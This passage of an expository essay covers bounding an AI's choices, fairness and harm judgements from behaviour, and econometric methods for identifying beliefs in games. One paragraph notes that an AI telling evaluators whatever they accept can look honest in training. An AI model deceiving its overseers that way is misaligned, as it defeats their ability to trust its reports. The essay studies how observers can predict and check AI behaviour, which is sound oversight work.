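where z is the fixed value of blood pressure and s and s* are now averages among patients with both c and z. The condition is hard to meet for an uncommon context. If a quarter of patients have the symptoms, it can't hold unless more than three quarters of all patients already have the new blood pressure. It is so demanding because the drug might change who has the symptoms. For a context the drug can't change, such as age, an observer who knew that the AI understood this could apply the simpler condition within each age group.

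Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients already have a blood pressure of 1 and the AI can choose from three treatments.

| Treatment | Share doing well among patients with Z = 1 | Lowest share with Z fixed at 1 | Highest share with Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| B | 75% | 0.675 | 0.775 |
| C | 30% | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Treatment A beats C by at least 0.72 − 0.37 = 0.35, so the AI will not choose C, whichever model it has. The ranges for A and B overlap, so the observer can't tell which of the two it will choose. The AI is weakly but not strongly predictable, which may be enough if C is the dangerous treatment.

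### More environments, and vaguer changes

An AI that is grounded in several environments is easier to predict. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet. Among ordinary patients, 40 per cent already have the required combination, and of these 90 per cent do well under the first treatment and 40 per cent under the second. The first treatment's lowest possible advantage over the second is 0.36 − (0.16 + 0.6) = −0.4. Suppose the AI is also grounded in a trial in which a drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at the required level. In that trial 80 per cent of patients had the required diet, and the treatments had the same success rates among them. The lowest possible advantage rises to 0.72 − (0.32 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the observer can rule out the second treatment as the AI's choice.

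In general, each environment gives a lower limit for d and an upper limit for d*. The observer takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, even if they come from different environments, and can rule out d* if that lower limit exceeds that upper limit. An extra environment can never make the bound worse.

The AI's choices are much harder to predict if it knows only that something about blood pressure will be different. Bellot and colleagues prove that the gap between any two decisions can then be anything from −1 to 1, however much data the observer has. For instance, the AI might suppose that every patient's blood pressure will switch from high to low or from low to high. The record does not show how any patient would respond after that switch, so one treatment might help everybody and the other nobody.

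Some information about the new setting improves matters. Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for older patients, of whom 90 per cent have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 per cent in the record. Both the AI and the observer know these figures, but not why they differ. For patients with a blood pressure of 1, Bellot and colleagues' bound on the gap for d over d* is then

1 − [2 − P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P_d*(Z = 1, Y = 0)] / P_new(Z = 1).

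(This is the case in which the AI sees only blood pressure. The general formula in the paper's main text has a sign wrong, but the appendix has it right.)

For decision 1 over decision 0, the bound is 1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.9, or about −0.56. For decision 0 over decision 1, it is −1, which is no better than knowing nothing. Bellot and colleagues say this bound is not always the tightest possible, and here a direct count of patients raises the second bound to −0.89. With the three treatments, the same formula can rule out a decision. If the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 rises from 90 to 95 per cent for unknown reasons, treatment A still beats C by at least 0.32 among those patients.

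### Fairness and harm as the AI sees them

An observer may also want to know whether the AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define fairness and harm using counterfactuals in the AI's model.

One measure of fairness compares how well members of one group do under a decision with how well the same people would have done as members of another group. The AI regards the decision as fair if the difference is zero. Suppose that 70 per cent of the first group do well. If they had belonged to the other group, anywhere from none to all of them might have done well, so subtracting the actual rate from the hypothetical one gives a difference between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1. Behaviour therefore can't show that an AI considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision close to fair.

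An experiment that changed group membership itself would help, such as one that changed the name on a job application and kept everything else the same. If the AI were also grounded in that experiment, the observer could calculate the difference exactly. Data on the other group aren't enough, because its members may differ in other ways.

Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which compares giving everyone one value of an attribute with giving everyone the other, while holding all other variables fixed. They show that behaviour narrows the possible values of this quantity, but their bounds always include zero too, so an observer could never use them to establish that the AI thinks it is discriminating.

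Harm is easier to bound. On the definition they use, a decision harms a patient who would have done well under a default decision but does badly under this one. Let E be the share who do well under the decision and E₀ the share who do well under the default. Then the share the decision harms is between

max(0, E₀ − E) and min(E₀, 1 − E).

(The paper prints a different pair of limits, which apply to the share of patients who would do well under *both* decisions. The limits above follow from its definition of harm.)

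In the medical example, 60 per cent of patients do well under decision 1 and 40 per cent under decision 0. If decision 1 is the default, a grounded AI must think that decision 0 harms between 20 and 60 per cent of patients. The minimum is 20 per cent because the share who do well falls by that much. If decision 0 is the default, the AI must think that decision 1, the treatment it prefers, harms between 0 and 40 per cent. If it thinks the treatment harms 40 per cent, it must also think the treatment helps the other 60 per cent.

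The two cases differ in what the record contains. In the case with patients, it includes outcomes for both decisions, so the observer knows both averages and is unsure only about which patients are in each. In the fairness case, the observer doesn't have the second average, because nobody has seen members of one group as members of the other.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real AI systems will not meet these assumptions exactly. The table shows how the lowest possible gaps change when blood pressure is fixed at 1 and the observer assumes less.

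| What the observer assumes | Decision 1 over 0 | Decision 0 over 1 | Treatment A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding and a known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.35 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.15 |
| The AI pursues a proxy for the known goal | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.35 |

In the second row, the AI is only approximately grounded. For each decision, its model's probability for any event can differ from the true one by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimate the first two gaps as −0.55 and −0.88 by sampling possible distributions and taking the lowest values they find. Sampling tends to miss the extremes, and the exact minimums are −0.6 and −0.9. For decision 1 over decision 0, for example, the AI could underestimate two relevant probabilities by 0.1 each, which would lower the gap from −0.4 to −0.6. Modest errors like these don't change the unfavourable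 result for treatment C.

The AI may also choose imperfectly. Bellot and colleagues represent this with a threshold λ (lambda), and the observer can rule out d* only if the lowest gap exceeds λ. An AI that reliably notices differences of 0.2 will still avoid C, but one that notices only differences above 0.4 might choose it. A threshold suits an agent that ignores small differences and always acts on large ones. It does not suit the traveller at the bridge, who with β = 1 would choose an option that was better by 0.35 only 59 per cent of the time. Ruling out the worse option would then be a serious mistake.

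A proxy goal makes the AI's choices even harder to predict. Suppose the hospital measures health with a biomarker, while the AI has learned its own measure of health. The observer assumes that when the biomarker is good, the AI's measure is also good with probability at least α. The lowest gap for d over d* is then αP_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1. With α = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for decision 1 over decision 0, and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for decision 0 over decision 1.

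Bellot and colleagues take this to suggest that an observer could bound the behaviour of an AI with a proxy goal. That is true, but this particular bound can never be above zero, since α and the probability are both at most 1, so an observer could never use it to rule out a decision. The assumption is one-sided, and allows patients with a bad biomarker to count as good results by the AI's measure. If the observer could also assume that a bad biomarker means a bad result by that measure at least 90 per cent of the time, treatment A would beat C by at least 0.9 × (0.72 + 0.63) − 1 = 0.215. However, the biomarker and the AI's measure might agree in training and disagree afterwards.

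Knowing the causal graph can help more than any of these relaxations hurts. Suppose the observer records whether each patient exercises, and knows that nothing else affects both blood pressure and health. Among patients who exercise, those with a natural blood pressure of 1 are then a good guide to how the rest would do on the drug, and the same is true among patients who don't exercise. In the original example, every patient with a blood pressure of 1 does well under decision 1, so everybody on the drug would too. Suppose also that half of the patients with a blood pressure of 1 exercise, and that under decision 0, 60 per cent of that half do well and 40 per cent of the other half do. Bellot and colleagues' formula then puts the share who would do well on the drug under decision 0 between 0.44 and 0.56. It gives a range because the drug might affect who exercises. Decision 1 therefore does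 better by at least 0.44, whereas without the extra knowledge it might have done worse by 0.4.

But this works only if the AI's model makes the same assumption about the causal graph. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI about the assumption, but the AI would also have to believe it.

### Where the predictions come from

These bounds use only the effects of each decision, so a hospital that had run its own trial of the treatments would get the same numbers without watching the AI. The AI's choices matter because they have to include each decision often enough to show its effects. Inferring the AI's beliefs from these facts about patients then depends mostly on grounding.

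Grounding is therefore the assumption that most needs independent support. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related result about agents that pursue goals. If an agent is not competent at some of its goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. The false model fits everything the agent does, so the observer has to check it against the world.

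The observer must also assume that the AI acts on what it believes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied this in a simple grid world, where agents sometimes chose badly even though the model still contained the information they needed. The gap shrank after the agents reasoned, but changes in the accuracy of their stated beliefs explained only a small part of the changes in their choices. For agents like these, an observer would need a large λ, and perhaps a better account of choice than a threshold.

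Worst-case bounds can make agents seem less predictable than they are. The AI in the medical example would prefer decision 0 only if it held something like the second model, in which every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes does well under decision 0 and badly under decision 1. Few doctors would believe this after seeing decision 1 succeed with every patient whose blood pressure was already 1, but the bounds give this model as much weight as any other. Bellot and colleagues contrast their method with work by Yoshua Bengio and others, which assigns probabilities to rival theories. That would give more useful predictions, but the observer would have to justify the starting probabilities, and an AI's ideas about medicine may be stranger than a doctor's.

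Some evidence suggests that capable language models are fairly predictable in practice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put each case to a model in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets at stated odds. They used some of the model's answers to infer a single number for its belief about the case, and used that number to predict the other answers.

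For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order. They were much less accurate for weaker models. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two of the three ways of describing the stakes, or to two of the three areas, it still predicted the most capable models' answers in the third quite accurately.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the kind of change Bellot and colleagues study. In Smolin and Wilder's work, the patient stays the same and only the question changes. Even in a new area, the observer first collects some of the model's answers about each case and infers the belief from those. The way the model turns a belief into a choice carries over. An observer of the hospital's AI would need to know what the AI believes about patients on a drug it has never encountered.

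One way to predict an AI system's choices in a new setting is to ask it. Bellot and colleagues leave out such self-reports because they may not match what the system does. However, Smolin and Wilder find that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models, so the answers could well narrow the range of predictions. Training an AI to answer honestly would also help, but Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee this, even if the feedback is always correct. An AI that says whatever its evaluators would accept can behave exactly like an honest one in training.

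Another approach is to work out exactly which models fit a given record. Levine proposes this as a first step for agents that respond well to many changes, starting with two-variable diagrams, where mathematicians can compute the whole set of models. Bellot and colleagues' bounds do not account for sampling error, which a hospital with only a few hundred patients would also have to consider.

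## What changes when the agent's payoff depends on what others do?

Drivers, firms and voters respond to what they expect of each other, so an agent that deals with them needs beliefs about their choices. The patients in the hospital example don't change their behaviour based on which treatment they expect the AI to choose.

Suppose the bridge is always open but has only one lane, and a second driver arrives from the far side at the same time as the traveller. The traveller gains v = 3 by crossing if the lane is clear, and loses c = 2 if it meets the other driver and has to reverse. Its belief b is now the probability that the other driver will take the long way. The choice formula is the same as before:

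log-odds of crossing = β[b(v + c) − c].

Suppose both drivers have these preferences, β = 1, and correct beliefs about each other. In one equilibrium, each crosses with probability 0.555, so each assigns probability 0.445 to the lane being clear.

### Public and secret bonuses

For a traveller alone at the bridge, a bonus m for getting across revealed the belief, because each unit of bonus raised the log-odds by βb. Now suppose someone publicly offers the bonus to both drivers. The other driver becomes more likely to cross, so b falls as m rises. The log-odds change at the rate

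β[b + (v + c + m) × (change in b per unit of m)].

The observer wants to measure only the first term. In the example, a public bonus of 1 raises each driver's crossing probability to 0.599 and lowers b to 0.401. The log-odds rise by 0.18, so an observer using the original method would report a belief of 0.18. If the other driver's reaction had lowered b by more than 0.074, the log-odds would have fallen and the method would have given a negative probability.

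A bonus that only the traveller knows about solves the problem. The other driver doesn't react, so b stays at 0.445 and the log-odds rise by 0.445. But the traveller must also be confident that the bonus is secret, because its belief will fall as before if it suspects that the other driver has a similar offer.

The secret bonus works because it affects the traveller's payoff but not its belief, which is an exclusion restriction. Econometricians can rarely make secret offers to firms, so they usually look instead for a variable that affects the other player's payoff, and therefore this player's belief, but doesn't directly affect this player's own payoff. One example is a toll that only the other driver pays and that the traveller knows about. Any change the toll causes in the traveller's behaviour must come from a change in its belief.

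*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) lists this restriction among the standard conditions for identifying payoffs in a game. It is needed because a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, while the data show only how the player responds to what it expects on average. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (Liu, Vuong and Xu, 2018) studies games in which players choose between two actions and their private information may be correlated. It finds that without restrictions of this kind, or assumptions about the form of the payoffs, the set of payoffs that fit the data is unbounded and quite large.

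Predictions are also harder in games. For a lone traveller, an observer who knew β could predict the effect of a toll without separating beliefs from preferences. At the one-lane bridge, a toll of 1 on both drivers cuts each one's crossing probability from 0.56 to 0.44. Another pair of drivers, with v = 1.33, c = 0.67 and the same β, also cross with probability 0.56, but the toll cuts this to 0.39. The second pair mind meeting each other less, so the lower chance of meeting offsets less of the toll. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues that extends this to dynamic games, in which players choose repeatedly. Even the effect of adding a known amount to a player's payoff is not identified in these games, although it is for a single agent.

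### When there are several equilibria

The one-lane bridge has two more equilibria. In each, a bold driver crosses with probability 0.88 and a timid driver crosses with probability 0.20. The bold driver believes there is a 0.80 probability that the lane is clear, while the timid driver believes it is 0.12. Both beliefs are correct, and the drivers have identical preferences.

Suppose the drivers play one of these equilibria on half the days and the other on the rest, perhaps because they take turns being bold. Each driver then crosses on 54 per cent of days. An observer who assumed a single equilibrium would conclude that each driver believes the lane is clear with probability 0.46, although neither driver holds that belief on any day.

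Both drivers set out across the bridge on 17 per cent of days, but they would do so on 29 per cent if they chose independently, with the same probabilities every day. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a test by De Paula and Tang that uses such correlations. If each player's private information is independent of the others', their actions should be independent once the observer accounts for everything they all know. Any remaining correlation suggests that the data mix several equilibria. The observer can also use it to tell whether players want to match or avoid each other, even without an exclusion restriction.

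The test assumes that the players don't share relevant knowledge that the observer lacks. If both drivers can see fog on the bridge and the observer has no record of it, their choices will be correlated even in a single equilibrium. *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (2020) proposes tests that allow for correlated information by comparing decisions across related games. In a game that lasts several periods, for example, they compare one player's action in one period with another player's action in a different period.

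### Which firm enters?

In the standard example of multiple equilibria, two firms decide whether to enter a market. Firm i would earn eᵢ if it were alone, and dᵢ less if the other firm entered too. A firm that stays out earns 0. Both firms know e₁ and e₂, but the observer doesn't. If 0 < e₁ < d₁ and 0 < e₂ < d₂, either firm would make money alone, but both would lose money if both entered. There is an equilibrium in which only firm 1 enters and another in which only firm 2 does, and the model doesn't determine which one they play.

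Suppose e₁ and e₂ are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and d₁ and d₂ are between 0 and 1. The observer has records from a very large number of markets.

| Outcome | Probability according to the model | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 1/4 | 25% |
| Both enter | (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)/4 | 8% |
| Only firm 1 enters | Between [1 + (1 − d₁)d₂]/4 and (1 + d₂)/4 | 28.5% |
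| Only firm 2 enters | Between [1 + (1 − d₂)d₁]/4 and (1 + d₁)/4 | 38.5% |

The lower limit in the third row counts the markets in which firm 1 must be the only entrant. The upper limit adds all the markets that could support either firm, which make up a share d₁d₂/4 of the total. (In such markets there is also an equilibrium in which both firms randomise, but it would sometimes leave the market empty, and the observed 25 per cent leaves no room for that.)

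1. The second row gives (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.32.
2. The upper limit in the third row gives 0.285 ≤ (1 + d₂)/4, so d₂ is at least 0.14.
3. The upper limit in the fourth row gives 0.385 ≤ (1 + d₁)/4, so d₁ is at least 0.54.
4. Because of the equation in step 1, a larger d₁ means a smaller d₂. So d₁ can be at most 0.63, and d₂ at most 0.30.

The two effects are partially identified. I generated these shares from d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.2, with each firm entering half of the markets that could support either.

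An observer who assumed that firm 1 always took those markets would instead find d₁ = 0.63 and d₂ = 0.14, and one who assumed that firm 2 always did would find d₁ = 0.54 and d₂ = 0.30. Each assumption fits the data perfectly.

Both equilibria have exactly one entrant, so counting entrants avoids the question of which firm enters. But the count gives only the equation in step 1, so an observer would have to add an assumption to find the two effects. Assuming they are equal, for example, gives 0.43 for each, which is wrong in both cases.

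Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls a model like this incomplete because it predicts several possible outcomes without specifying how the players choose among them. She connects the term with Tamer (2003) and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009). She reports every parameter value that fits the data under some way of choosing, then shows how each further assumption shrinks that set. She cites a warning from Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) against choosing assumptions just because they make a quantity identifiable. Assuming that firm 1 always enters first would be a clear example, unless there were some reason to believe it.

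### Players who are wrong about each other

Equilibrium also requires players to have correct beliefs about each other's behaviour, which is doubtful in a new market. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, asks what an observer can learn without this assumption. In his simplest case, two firms each choose between a promotional price and a regular one. A firm's choices satisfy

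Q = g₀ + b(g₁ − g₀),

where b is its belief that the rival will charge the regular price, and g₀ and g₁ are its gains from charging the regular price itself when the rival's price is promotional and regular. The observer can calculate Q from how often the firm chooses each price, if the distribution of the random terms is known. That leaves one equation with three unknowns.

If the observer has enough data on prices, sales and costs to work out g₀ and g₁, the equation gives the firm's belief, as long as the rival's price matters to the firm. The observer can then compare the belief with what the rival actually does, and check whether it makes sense for a player who thinks the other is rational. At the one-lane bridge, the other driver will cross with a probability between 0.12 and 0.95 whatever that driver believes, so the traveller should put the probability that the lane is clear between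 0.05 and 0.88. If each driver also knows that the other reasons this way, and so on without limit, the range narrows to between 0.12 and 0.80, which are the beliefs of the timid and bold drivers.

Without data on payoffs, the observer needs the exclusion restriction. Let the other driver alone pay a toll, which the traveller knows about, and let L₀, L₁ and L₂ be the traveller's log-odds when this toll is 0, 1 and 2. Since the traveller's own payoffs stay the same,

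L₁ − L₀ = β(v + c)(b₁ − b₀),

L₂ − L₀ = β(v + c)(b₂ − b₀).

Dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown β(v + c):

(b₁ − b₀)/(b₂ − b₀) = (L₁ − L₀)/(L₂ − L₀).

The observer can calculate the right-hand side from the traveller's choices. If the traveller's beliefs are correct, the result must equal the same ratio for the other driver's actual behaviour. The table shows this test for two travellers with mistaken beliefs, both with v = 3, c = 2 and β = 1.

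| Other driver's toll | Chance that the lane is clear | Jumpy traveller's belief | Jumpy traveller's log-odds | Sluggish traveller's belief | Sluggish traveller's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of changes | 0.5 | | 0.75 | | 0.5 |

The jumpy traveller, who overreacts to a small toll, fails the test. The sluggish traveller passes despite underestimating every change by half, because halving both changes leaves their ratio the same. So failing the test is evidence against correct beliefs, but passing it is only weak evidence for them.

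As with the pessimistic traveller earlier, an observer who assumed that the sluggish traveller's beliefs were correct would misjudge the traveller's preferences. The log-odds rise by 1 as the chance of a clear lane rises by 0.4, so the observer would estimate v + c as 2.5 instead of 5.

Outside information about the traveller's beliefs at two of the tolls would correct this. Suppose the observer learns, perhaps by asking, that the traveller's belief is 0.5 with no toll and 0.7 with a toll of 2. Then β(v + c) = 1/0.2 = 5 and βc = 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2, so the belief at a toll of 1 must be (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, prove a similar general result for dynamic games. The exclusion restriction lets an observer test whether beliefs are in equilibrium, and reliable estimates of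 beliefs at two values of the excluded variable are then enough to identify the players' beliefs and payoffs.

### Burger King's beliefs

Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their method to the competition between McDonald's and Burger King over how many restaurants to open in different parts of the United Kingdom. They found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs about McDonald's. When they assumed unbiased beliefs, their estimate of competition's effect on profits was substantially closer to zero. This is the same kind of error as in the sluggish traveller case.

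The result depends on the excluded variable. Aguirregabiria's examples of suitable variables include a firm's own input prices, its existing capital and whether it is already in the market. Suppose a chain already has restaurants in a town. These affect the chain's costs of operating there, but a rival's profits this year depend on how many restaurants the chain runs this year, not on how many it ran last year. The restriction would fail if the rival also learned something about local demand from the existing restaurants that the observer didn't know. The rival might then open a restaurant because it expected more customers, and the observer would wrongly attribute the decision to the rival's beliefs about the chain.

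Hidden differences in demand can also make competition look weaker than it is, because good locations attract both firms. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe two other studies where ignoring lasting differences between markets strongly biased the estimated effect of competition towards zero. An estimate that looks too small could therefore come from biased beliefs, hidden demand or both. The finding about Burger King is still plausible, and other researchers have reported biased beliefs in markets where firms had little experience, such as American telecommunications and British electricity after deregulation.

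Some variables that help to identify competition don't help to identify beliefs. In 1982, the economist Timothy Bresnahan showed that observers can measure how competitively firms behave by using changes in demand that alter the firms' revenue but not their costs. Aguirregabiria points out that this works only if the quantity being measured stays constant. A firm's belief about its rival will usually change when demand changes, so the method fails for beliefs, just as the public bonus does. Changes in a rival's costs avoid the problem. In entry games, where a firm's costs don't depend on what its rival does, an observer who also has revenue data can even use them to measure the size of each change in belief.

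### When the observer doesn't know who knew what

In the entry game, each firm knew how profitable the other would be, but at the bridge neither driver knew the other's random term. These are assumptions about the information structure, and an observer can easily get them wrong. For example, the drivers at the bridge might see a traffic light that the observer can't. Exactly one driver would then cross each time, and an observer who thought they were choosing independently couldn't explain why.

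One solution is to allow for every possible information structure. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris showed that the outcomes players could reach in equilibrium under some information structure are the "Bayes correlated equilibria" of the game. In such an equilibrium, players act as if a mediator had privately recommended an action to each of them, and none could gain by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light is one such mediator. An observer can keep every set of payoffs for which some Bayes correlated equilibrium matches the data, and reject the rest. Allowing for more kinds of information usually makes the result less precise, because more sets of payoffs fit the data.

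This approach also handles multiple equilibria in one-shot games, because a mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is itself a Bayes correlated equilibrium. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) shows that the corresponding property can fail in dynamic games. Its method allows for unknown information but therefore assumes that all the data come from one equilibrium.

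*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) studies where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants in the United States, without assuming what the firms know or which equilibrium they play. It uses Bayes stable equilibrium, a stricter condition than Bayes correlated equilibrium, intended for firms that can react after seeing each other's choices. The set of payoffs that fit the data is never larger under the stricter condition, and in this application it can be substantially smaller. The extra precision depends on assuming that the firms have settled into choices they would not want to change, which is more reasonable for established restaurants than for a new market.

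### What firms' output reveals about their information

Sometimes the observer wants to learn what information the agents have. Miyashita (2026), in *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, studies this in games where each player's best action is a linear function of its estimates of an unknown state and of the others' actions. In his main example, many firms choose how much to produce without knowing demand. If a firm's output closely follows demand, the firm may have good information about demand, or it may be responding to other firms that do.

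Miyashita proves that even complete data on demand and output, together with known payoffs, cannot identify the information structure. Whatever signals the firms receive, the outcome is the same as if each had received a single signal made up of the true state and some noise. But the data do identify these simple signals, and they set a minimum on what each firm really knows. A firm's output can depend only on its information, so the information must be at least as good a guide to demand as the output is. If σ² is the variance of demand, s is the average change in a firm's output per unit of demand, and w is the variance of its output when demand is fixed, the firm's information must remove at least a share

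s²σ² / (s²σ² + w)

of the uncertainty about demand. The observer can calculate s and w from the distribution of output at just two levels of demand.

For example, suppose that σ² = 1 and that each firm runs its own survey of demand and reads a public forecast, both with an error variance of 1. Together, these remove 67 per cent of the firm's uncertainty. In equilibrium, with no tax, the firm puts a weight of 0.25 on its survey and 0.125 on the forecast. It puts less weight on the forecast because its rivals have read it too and will produce more when it predicts high demand. These weights give s = 0.375 and w = 0.078, so the observer can conclude that the firm's information removes at least 64 per cent of its uncertainty.

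The minimum is close to the truth here, but it isn't always. For example, a firm that cared only about matching its rivals could know demand perfectly, but if the rivals ignored demand, the firm's output would show no sign of that knowledge. When players don't affect each other's payoffs, the minimum is exact.

The observer can use the minimum to predict the effects of a new policy. If the government takes a share τ of the price, Miyashita's bound on the part of tax revenue that comes from fluctuations in demand is

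revenue ≥ τ(1 − τ)ρ / (2 − τ)²,

where ρ is the average of the firms' minimum shares. With a tax of 20 per cent and ρ = 0.64, the guaranteed amount is 0.032, and the firms in the example would actually generate 0.041. (The paper gives a similar bound for producers' profits, but its own profit formula implies that the bound should be half as large.)

### Predicting play without knowing the information

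*Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (2022), by Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris, takes a more general approach to such predictions. The observer knows the payoffs in the old and new games but not the players' information, which is assumed to stay the same. The method finds every pair of outcomes, one for each game, that the players could produce with the same information and in which the old game's outcome matches the record. If there are finitely many states, players and actions, the possible outcomes in the new game are the solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities.

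Suppose the original traveller, alone at a bridge that may be closed, always takes the option with the higher expected payoff and has correct beliefs given its information, which the observer can't see. With v = 3 and c = 2, it crosses whenever it thinks the probability that the bridge is open is above 0.4. It crosses on 75 per cent of days. The bridge is open on 72 per cent of the days it crosses and 24 per cent of the days it doesn't.

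If the loss c rises to 3, the traveller will cross only if it believes the probability that the bridge is open is at least 0.5. On days when it stayed away before, its belief was at most 0.4, so it will still stay away. On the other days, it might always have put the probability at 0.72, in which case it will still cross on 75 per cent of days. Or it might have been certain that the bridge was open on 33 per cent of days and thought the chances were even on the other 42 per cent. It could then stay away whenever it thought the chances were even, and cross on only 33 per cent of days.

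So the traveller will cross on between 33 and 75 per cent of days. If the observer had known only that the bridge is open 60 per cent of the time, the range would have been 20 to 100 per cent. In a game, the calculation covers all the players' information at once, including what each player's information indicates about the others'. The range can be wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing who knew what. It does assume that the players' information stays the same, which may not be true if higher stakes give them a reason to find out more.

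### Who influences whom?

In the examples so far, the observer knew which players affected each other. With a large group, such as a legislature, the observer may mainly want to find this out. In *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2015), Jean Honorio and Luis Ortiz try to learn it from records of joint actions, including votes in the US Congress. Each player chooses yes or no, and a weight for each pair of players measures how much one wants to agree or disagree with the other. Honorio and Ortiz look for weights whose equilibria include most of the observed votes. They also have to keep the number of equilibria small, because if every player were indifferent between yes and no, every possible result would be an equilibrium and the model would fit any votes without explaining them.

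Different weights can produce the same equilibria. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat always vote the same way. Bob and Cat may both copy Ann, or Ann and Bob may both copy Cat, where the person being copied has no preference between yes and no. Both games have the same two equilibria, all three voting yes and all three voting no. Honorio and Ortiz's statistical model uses nothing about a game except its set of equilibria, so even an unlimited record of votes could not show whether Ann or Cat was the leader. A lobbyist who persuades Ann to vote yes changes all three votes in the first game but only hers in the second.

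People may also vote alike because they have similar views rather than because they influence each other. Liu and colleagues show that an observer can separate these explanations with suitable exclusion restrictions. The observer could start with something that changes Ann's reasons for voting yes but doesn't directly affect Bob or Cat. If their votes changed too, they would be responding to hers.

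## Can behaviour reveal how deeply an agent reasons or what it conceals?

At the one-lane bridge, each further step of reasoning about the other driver narrowed the range of beliefs that made sense. Most people stop after a few steps, and how many they take affects what they do. They may also take into account that someone is watching them. A driver who takes the long way may have thought hard about the other driver, or may want a toll-keeper to think that crossing isn't worth much to them.

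### Steps of reasoning

Economists often study depth of reasoning with guessing games. In one version, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer their number is to half of the other's. Level-k models of such games start from a level-0 player, who follows a simple rule such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If level 0 chooses at random, level 1 guesses 25 and level 2 guesses 12 or 13. As with the recursive best responses described earlier, the guess predicted for each level depends on what the modeller assumes about level 0.

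Orders of rationality avoid that assumption. A first-order rational player gives a best response to some belief about the other player, which rules out guesses above 50. A second-order rational player also believes that the other player is first-order rational, which rules out guesses above 25. The limit falls to 13 for the third order and 7 for the fourth.

A single guess shows little about how the player arrived at it. A player who guesses 1 may have followed every step of the argument, but may also just have a hunch that the other player will guess 2, as Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) point out in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*. Someone who could follow the argument through any number of steps should still guess 25 against an opponent who is likely to guess 50.

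Even without lucky hunches, two unknowns determine how deeply a player seems to reason. Let c be the number of steps the player can manage, and m the number it expects of its opponent. The player gains nothing by going more than one step beyond the opponent, so

depth shown = min(c, m + 1).

A player with c = 2 and m = 3 shows a depth of 2, and so does a player with c = 10 and m = 1. An observer who sees a depth of 2 learns only that either c is 2 and m is at least 1, or m is 1 and c is at least 2. If an experimenter could raise m, the second player's depth would rise and the first player's would stay the same.

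### The ring-game experiment

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured people's orders of rationality with four-player ring games. Each player chooses a, b or c, and their payoff depends on their own choice and the choice of the player in the next position, with position 4 leading back to position 1. The player in position 4 has a dominant action, which is best whatever anyone else does.

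Subjects played two of these games, taking every position in each. The games differed only in the payoffs for position 4, where the dominant action was a in one game and c in the other. A subject in position 3 faced the same payoffs in both games, and had a reason to change action only if they expected the player in position 4 to respond to the new payoffs. A subject in position 2 also had to expect the player in position 3 to anticipate that response, and position 1 required one more step of the same reasoning.

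| Order of rationality | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same in both | Same in both | Same in both | a, then c | 27 |
| 2 | Same in both | Same in both | a, then b | a, then c | 31 |
| 3 | Same in both | b, then a | a, then b | a, then c | 25 |
| 4 | a, then c | b, then a | a, then b | a, then c | 26 |

Another 7 of the 116 subjects fitted none of these patterns. So 71 per cent were at least second-order rational, 44 per cent at least third-order, and 22 per cent fourth-order, the highest order that a four-player ring can detect. *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (Kneeland, 2015) lists every subject's choices. Of the 109 subjects in its table, 79 matched a pattern exactly, and Kneeland classified the other 30 by allowing for mistakes.

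The method relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that people who reason only a few steps do not respond to changes in payoffs further round the ring than their reasoning reaches. The toll that only the other driver paid played a similar role in the one-lane bridge example. Without the restriction, a subject who never thought about position 4 might change action in position 3 for some other reason.

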